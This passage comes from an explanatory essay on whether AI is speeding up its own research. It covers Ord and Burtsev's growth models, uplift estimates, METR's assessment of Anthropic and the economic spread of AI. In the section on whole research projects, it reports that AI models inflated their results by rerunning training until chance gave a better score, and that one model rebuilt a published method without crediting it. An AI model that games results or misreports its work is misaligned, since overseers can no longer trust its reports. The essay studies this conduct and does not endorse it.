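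| Data centres | 4 months to 5 years | Construction and power supply |
| Chip-making equipment | Decades | Building and testing physical prototypes |

An AI agent can rewrite its own software in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly because the underlying model stays the same. At the other extreme, he estimates that developing a successor to EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips, would take decades. Epoch AI reports that data centres typically take one to two years to build, though Colossus took only 122 days and Meta's Hyperion will take four or five years.

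Model training lies in between. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put a leading training run at about three months and the time between leading models at one to two years. Companies now release models more often, but a new release may be an existing model with more post-training.

A company can use a better algorithm to train an equally good model sooner, instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought's central estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. On this estimate, retraining slows the acceleration only a little. It raises the number of doublings to six, because one extra doubling goes into halving the training time.

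The delay is longer if companies automate research before they have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity in 5 months without retraining, in 10 months if training initially takes 30 days, and in 16 months if it initially takes 100 days. All three versions reach infinity because the simulation has no minimum training time. Trammell explains that there should be one, because training runs and experiments include calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more experiments to run side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten this sequence.

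Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a company that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. If a company wants the most useful computation by a given date, the best length is 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of chips and algorithms. This is 8.6 months using Epoch AI's central figures, but it would fall to about one month if algorithms improved ten times as fast. The recent lengthening is therefore weak evidence that rounds would stay long once research sped up.

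### From human speed to machine speed

Ord combines a floor on generation time with a ceiling on capability to describe four phases:

1. People do almost all the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so rounds get shorter and growth is super-exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at machine speed.
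4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each round improves AI by 50 percent and rounds shorten from a year to a minimum of a month. Growth then rises from 1.5-fold to 130-fold a year. Forethought guesses that AI software has 20 to 53 doublings left, which would take roughly three to eight years at the faster rate. A hyperbola could fit only part of the period when rounds are getting shorter, because the growth rate rises more slowly as they approach the one-month minimum.

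The ceiling could be far below the highest intelligence that physics allows. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip or neural network may be much worse than some other design. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems. Training data could also lack information about skills that people rarely put into words. Forethought considered whether data shortages would stop progress from accelerating, and doubts that they would. Even if it is right, AI could remain weak in skills with little data while it keeps getting better at research.

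### Harmless infinities

Some metrics can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. A machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when engineers fix its last fault, and METR's time horizon behaves much like this. Ord notes that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. The model could still be uncreative or slow to learn from new examples, and another model could do harder work with less computing power. Even infinite efficiency might not be enough for dramatic change, because current training methods work best on tasks that can be scored automatically.

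Changing to a logarithmic scale can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity goes to infinity whenever the quantity does. It can change whether growth counts as super-exponential. A chess program's Elo rating, which is based on the logarithm of its odds of winning, would therefore go to infinity on the same date as those odds, while its percentage of wins would only reach 100.

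### Burtsev's reproduction number

Ord's two conditions concern the most extreme outcome. Mikhail Burtsev's threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* concerns small improvements, whose effects grow from one round to the next if feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of research. Burtsev calls the ratio of the two, which must be above 1, the reproduction number:

R = χa/h

- a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity.
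- χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next model.
- h is how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. (Burtsev writes σ for this.)

The factor χ is a useful addition because a company whose AI has more good ideas than its staff can check benefits little from the surplus. Extra money or staff can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1.

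Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes half a year to speed up research. The effect of a small improvement can then grow at most R-fold every half-year, however fast the research is. If R is 1.5, the limit is 2.25-fold a year, and cutting the delay to three months would raise the limit to about fivefold a year. This agrees with Ord, who shows that an equation with a fixed delay can produce super-exponential growth but not a singularity.

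Burtsev's simulations also include a ceiling. Research gets harder as AI approaches it, which eventually pushes R below 1. Without feedback, AI would take 24 years to get halfway to the ceiling.

| Highest value of R | Years to 50% of the ceiling | Years to 80% | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
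| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Even when R never rises above 0.2, feedback brings the 80 percent mark forward by 22 years. When R peaks just above 1, feedback brings the mark forward by 71 years, although R falls below 1 again well before AI is halfway to the ceiling. Passing 1 therefore doesn't mark a sharp change in the speed of progress. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different outcomes, so the dates aren't forecasts.

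### What a few rounds of data can't show

If the nth round of improvement takes 1/n years, the total time for all rounds is infinite, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years. With the same steady gains in both cases, the technology would reach infinity in the second case but never in the first. Yet the tenth rounds differ in length by only 2 percent, and no realistic measurement of the first ten rounds could tell the two cases apart.

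Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of growth, so Ord treats an elasticity above 1 today as limited evidence for a singularity, and an elasticity below 1 as limited evidence against it. Burtsev's R describes only the present, so researchers could in principle measure it now. But nobody has measured a, χ and h separately, and when R has just passed 1, the change is too gradual to distinguish from ordinary acceleration. If each round takes six months, three years of data cover only six rounds. R could also fall again as research gets harder.

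Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. A steady fall in those times would be a clearer sign of the second phase than a steeper rise in benchmark scores, because extra chips could also make scores rise faster.

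## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies keep most of their generation times secret, so outsiders look for other signs that AI is speeding up its own development. They rely on four quantities that are easy to confuse:

- the share of new code that AI writes
- the time AI saves on a task
- research uplift, which is how many times faster research gets done with AI than it would without it
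- the pace of capability gains, which is how quickly the resulting models improve on some metric

Many estimates of research uplift measure only how much AI speeds up the staff's own work. This labour uplift is usually larger than the uplift to research as a whole, because research also depends on chips for experiments.

One of these quantities can be large while the next is small. Suppose AI writes 90 percent of a company's code, and coding used to take 40 percent of the staff's time. People still have to tell the AI what to write and check the result, so coding gets only twice as fast. Work that took 100 hours now takes 80, a labour uplift of 1.25. If labour and computing power count equally in research and the company has no extra chips, research becomes 1.12 times as fast, the square root of 1.25. If better software accounts for 60 percent of AI progress and larger training runs account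 for the rest, AI progress as a whole gets 7 percent faster.

| With AI writing 90% of the code | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | All staff work 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift | 1.25 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Research uplift | 1.1 | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| Pace of capability gains | 1.07 | 1.15 | 2.3 |

According to *My picture of the present in AI*, a large speed-up in engineering had made overall progress only about 1.2 times faster, for the same reasons.

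### Code and working time

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software. Anthropic still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

Anthropic found that its engineers' daily code output was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

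Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold figure still implies a labour uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. For example, if the elasticity of research output with respect to code is one-third, eight times as much code means twice as much research, since the cube root of 8 is 2. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half of the new code were padding, the same calculation would give 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. There is also some reason to doubt the quality of the code, since METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a common benchmark.

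Time saved is easier to measure, because an experimenter can randomize the use of AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random half. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, though the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

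That trial used AI tools from early 2025, so it no longer shows what AI can do, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. METR began a second trial later that year. METR (2026) reported that developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the data were consistent with anything from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took about 4 percent less time. Both figures probably understate the savings, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

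AI also saves time on work that matters less. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take hasn't done ten times as much useful work if only one chart was needed.

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains, of about fourfold with the model Mythos Preview. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports of about 12-fold gains with later internal models. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that a fourfold labour uplift would make Anthropic's AI as valuable to it as having staff who worked four times as fast without AI, in meetings and reading as well as in coding.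 Redwood thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### Steeper trends since 2024

Benchmark scores avoid the problem of self-reports, but they don't show why progress has sped up. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in METR's time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which means just over twice as many doublings a year. Epoch AI compared progress on the same benchmark before and after October 2024 and found an acceleration of only 40 percent.

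AI's help with research probably didn't cause the changes in 2024, because METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down the following year. Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in its capabilities index and in time horizons roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning.

A boost from reinforcement learning may also be temporary. When reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of the computing power for training, a company can increase that share tenfold and raise the total by only 9 percent. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

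Time horizon estimates are now too imprecise to show whether that has happened. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 6 to 98 hours. Sky News' *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* attributes much of this uncertainty to a shortage of tasks hard enough to test the best models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about a single company comes from METR's work inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026)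 notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
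|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace, or nearly two years' worth in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor check on Anthropic's. METR's evidence doesn't rule out either explanation, so 1.4 should be treated as a serious possibility.

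The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could fit the scores of the released models alone. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. If so, the trend did steepen, but by less than METR estimates, because part of the year's gain came from one unusually strong model.

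Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled whether the conclusions were right.

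Anthropic's own figure had been slightly lower. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

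The margins of error are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, which matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

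### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would now be about 1.2. METR says this estimate is substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

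That leaves the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress triples if labour and research compute both triple, but rises only 1.8-fold if labour triples and compute stays the same. Measured in doublings, labour supplies 55 percent of the combined gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent would make AI labour responsible for 44 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and says the result doesn't depend on this equation.

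OpenAI's figures are ambiguous in the same way. The company tracks how many experiments each active experimenter runs, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that this number reached a record in August. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with a larger supply of computing power, so either could have caused it.

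METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more chips for research because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the extra experiments. A forecast of the next year should include that indirect effect, as long as the company can keep buying chips. A software intelligence explosion by definition happens on a fixed stock of chips, so only the labour part counts there, and Tadepalli's lower share is the relevant one.

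### Working back to labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of capability gains, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra runs the chain from the start of this section backwards:

1. Overall progress combines better software with larger training runs. If training compute hasn't sped up, software must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Software progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, labour uplift must be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9.
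3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months the uplift must be higher still. Cotra's rough figure is 10.

This is close to the 12-fold gain in the informal staff reports, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure, because squaring magnifies every error in the first step. The table repeats the calculation for different values of METR's estimate, assuming that software supplies 60 percent of progress and AI causes all of the acceleration. It leaves out Cotra's third step.

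| Pace of capability gains | Software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 4.0 | 16 |

The public data are compatible with a labour uplift anywhere from 3 to 16. If research compute also grew faster than before, as Tadepalli argues, these figures should be lower. Even the bottom of the range is well above the 1.3-fold gain in value that METR's survey respondents remembered for March 2025. It is also well above the 1.15- to 1.3-fold speedup in progress that Greenblatt, by Mowshowitz's account, had expected from AI in 2026.

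Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI is better at research and is improving faster than he had realised, which makes full automation look much nearer. He changed his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating on fixed chips. A modest rise in the capabilities index seems to have brought a large rise in research labour, which makes that part of the feedback loop stronger than he had thought. But the assessment doesn't show how much further labour can grow before experiments run short of chips.

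Davidson thinks the finding rules out the most severe bottlenecks, because AI labour has already doubled the pace without running into them. That inference depends on the speedup having come from AI labour. If Anthropic's experimental computing power grew alongside its AI labour, the company has not yet tested what happens when one grows without the other. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* cautions that some bottlenecks may not be visible yet because other obstacles come first.

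### Whole research projects

Uplift measures how much AI helps people who work with it. Two tests in 2026 instead gave AI an entire research problem, and in both it did much worse than the human researchers.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. However, its method slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to improve on the existing method.

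Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, even though their reasoning indicated that this was misleading. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that used such results would have to pay people to check all of them, which would reduce the time saved by using AI.

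The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several bad results. Implementing a known idea was therefore difficult, as well as coming up with a new one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a sharper division between engineering and research. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

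These tests are small, covering three human research results in total. They also set a high standard, because a successful paper may come after years of trying many ideas that failed, and a typical researcher given the same problem and budget might fail too. Recent models already do far better on the task than those of a year ago, and Owen and Bye expect newer ones to keep improving.

A company can speed up a great deal while people still choose the research questions, so the tests don't contradict METR's assessment. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November, AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments, and in some projects they propose ideas. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

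But the tests make the highest estimates of labour uplift harder to believe. If choosing and judging ideas takes 15 percent of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, Amdahl's law limits labour uplift to a factor of 6.7 unless researchers change how they work. A tenfold uplift would mean either that AI helps considerably with judgement, which neither test found, or that researchers have already changed how they work to take advantage of faster engineering.

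Tracking automation task by task would help settle this. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are its own judgements, but repeating them would show whether automation is spreading to the tasks that now hold research back.

### What developers and researchers expect

AI companies expect to automate much more of their research soon. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and in 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought one was a few years away. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Such extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the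 earlier ones, and the two tests of whole projects give reason to doubt that.

Companies that sell AI benefit from making it sound powerful, which is a reason to discount their forecasts. Anthropic's incentives were more mixed. A twofold speedup would bring it to a threshold in its own safety policy. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article by Chan and Huamani (2026), reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly calling for slower progress while METR was at work. Both facts make it less likely that Anthropic simply wanted a high number.

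Researchers disagree more than company leaders do. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to change gradually from an assistant into an independent developer, but they disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies. The interviews predate the acceleration at Anthropic, so they are better evidence of where researchers disagree than of what they would now predict.

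Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep their best research systems for internal use. That matters for measurement. In Anthropic's index, for example, the case for a lasting change in slope already depends on models that the public can't use.

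## From faster research to a changed economy

A model that only its developer can use changes little outside the company. Even a widely available technology changes the economy only as people put it to use, which can happen at once or take decades. The 1866 Atlantic telegraph cable narrowed the transatlantic gap in cotton prices within a year, because merchants could trade immediately on the prices they received. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, because owners first had to rebuild the factories.

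### Electric power in factories

Around 1990 the economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, used the history of the electric generator, or dynamo, to explain why computers had not yet made businesses much more productive. According to History News Network's account of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

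The gain came in the 1920s. According to David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, American manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than its labour and capital inputs for about three decades, then over 5 percent a year faster between 1919 and 1929. In the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 percent.

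A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts on several floors. Early electric factories mostly kept this layout, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. In the 1920s, many firms gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others.

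Most of the delay came from old factories that still worked. Scrapping a usable steam plant rarely paid, so many owners added motors to their existing equipment. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's argument, explains that this lowered measured productivity because the factory had more capital but not much more output. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional utilities began to cut their prices.

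Rising wages, as well as electricity, contributed to the productivity gains of the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages rose to 50 to 70 percent above their level a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. But the industries that electrified most also tended to have the largest gains in output per unit of capital, which is hard to explain by wages alone.

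### The productivity J-curve

A firm that adopts a technology like electricity or computing usually has to redesign jobs and retrain staff. Official statistics count the wages of the people who do this work but mostly leave out what they produce. Measured productivity therefore stalls or falls at first and rises later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve.

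Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For three years, ten of them redesign the work instead. Then those ten return to production, and each of the 100 workers makes 1.2 units a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output per worker | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Output per worker, counting the redesign at cost | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

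The official figures show a 10 percent fall that didn't happen. They also overstate the later gain in efficiency, because part of the extra output is a return on the redesign, which nobody recorded as an investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that correcting for this kind of unrecorded investment related to computers and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 percent above the official level.

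Because of the J-curve, flat productivity in a technology's first few years is not a good reason to dismiss the technology. But productivity would look much the same in those years if the technology were never going to raise it.

### Do newer technologies spread faster?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them.

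In a September 2025 guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the common claim that ChatGPT's early growth proves AI is spreading at record speed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they argue that this figure mostly counted curious people trying a free product, and that a year later the total had reached only about 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

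That last example also shows how quickly a delay can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the reasoning model automatically, and use of that model rose dramatically. Software companies can remove some obstacles with an update, but not those that require customers to redesign jobs.

### Christiano's output test

Christiano counts an AI transition as gradual if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and a doubling over eight years before the first two-year doubling begins. Output would have to grow 19 percent a year to double in four years, and it now grows about 3 percent a year.

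AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same rule to history and found only two apparent cases in which output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other, less certain, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Both rest on very rough estimates of ancient output. The Industrial Revolution counts as gradual under this rule, so an AI transition that did not would have no precedent in the better-documented part of history.

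Whether AI output overtakes human output depends on how fast AI output grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical case in which AI workers can completely replace people, so total output is human output plus AI output. This table extends the calculation to several growth rates for AI output, with human output growing by 3 percent a year.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the world economy over the previous four years |
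|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 97% | 2.2-fold |
| 4-fold | 49% | 1.7-fold |
| 5-fold | 32% | 1.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 12% | 1.3-fold |

Only the first row passes, and the boundary is growth of about 3.2-fold a year. Above that rate, AI goes from a small part of the economy to most of it before four years of rapid growth can accumulate.

Slow adoption can also make AI fail the test because, as Yudkowsky argued against Christiano, growth could then jump straight from an ordinary rate to a far higher one. Third, weak links in production could prevent both doublings.

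### The case for ordinary speed

Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. For example, a model that does well on tests may be too unreliable for a product, and users need time to learn what it is good for.

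Some products can also improve only through use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate with Narayanan, Cotra says this causes delays because developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that self-improving AI would still face these limits, because most of them lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although everyone involved knows how costly that is. In law, faster work may only let each side produce more arguments for the other to answer. They concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

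Radiology is one of the better examples of how a job may involve more than its individual tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists, since AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because AI lacks some particular skill.

### The case that AI workers remove the delays

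An AI system able to do a whole office job might help redesign the workplace around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do in a factory. It could read a company's documents, use its existing software, and pass on what it learned to thousands of copies of itself. New companies staffed mostly by AI could also take customers from older ones that were slow to change. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that gradual adoption in the past doesn't show that AI will follow the same pattern.

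Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a related disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve through repeated contact with real users, so slow adoption would also slow invention. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company develops superhuman AI largely inside its own lab, and the outside world has little chance to slow its progress.

This argument is strong for AI that can replace a worker outright, but there is little evidence that such AI exists yet. Todd reports that Anthropic asked 18 of its researchers in the spring, and only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague.

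Chips would be another limit. Todd estimated that the world's AI computing power could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities, or roughly 3 percent of the world's workforce. If that capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about four years to match the whole workforce, though more efficient software could shorten this. A chip that rents for $2 an hour can run about ten such workers, and Todd thinks the rent could approach $50 an hour if each worker did the job of an American office worker. Many less valuable jobs would then not be worth automating.

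### The figures in late 2026

Many people now use AI at work, but few use it heavily. According to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use it, including more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In 2025, Narayanan estimated that people used AI for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all working hours, which would raise labour productivity by less than 1 percent.

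AI's effects on business are correspondingly small. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten had seen no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

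National figures are harder to interpret. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, could still cite average economic growth in support of their view. In the third quarter, the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. But Axios attributes part of that to investment in AI, and building a data centre adds to output whether or not the centre later makes anyone more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

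AI companies are growing far faster. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Todd's later article, *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), put annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, most of it from data centres.

Revenue growth in 2025 exceeded the 3.2-fold boundary in the output test. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of world output, and few businesses keep growing this fast as they get larger. Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than companies earn from them, and most of that benefit does not appear in output statistics.

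So far, AI is spreading through the economy much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. This is weaker evidence against the other side, whose argument concerns AI workers that businesses don't yet have. The J-curve also predicts flat productivity alongside heavy investment just before a large gain. It would be more useful to track the share of working hours in which AI does the work, because that share should rise before the productivity statistics do.

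### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Because only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, that research can accelerate even if AI improves slowly at most other work.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 20 percent less time than the one before, so software progress is speeding up. If each doubling improves AI's office work by only half as much as the last, progress in office work slows down, because the gains shrink faster than the doubling time does. If the gains shrink by just 10 percent each time, progress in office work speeds up too.

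The gains could shrink in work such as business strategy, because a computer can't check a strategy as it can check code or a proof, and because good training data may be scarce. Results were already uneven in 2026, when AI greatly sped up the solution of famous open problems in mathematics while American output per hour grew at an ordinary rate.

A narrow acceleration might later spread to the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system built to improve benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while they work. Either would help in jobs where data are scarce, and the economy could then change quickly after barely responding for a long time.

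The wider economy can also hold back the research, because AI companies need customers or investors to pay for their chips and communities willing to accept their data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
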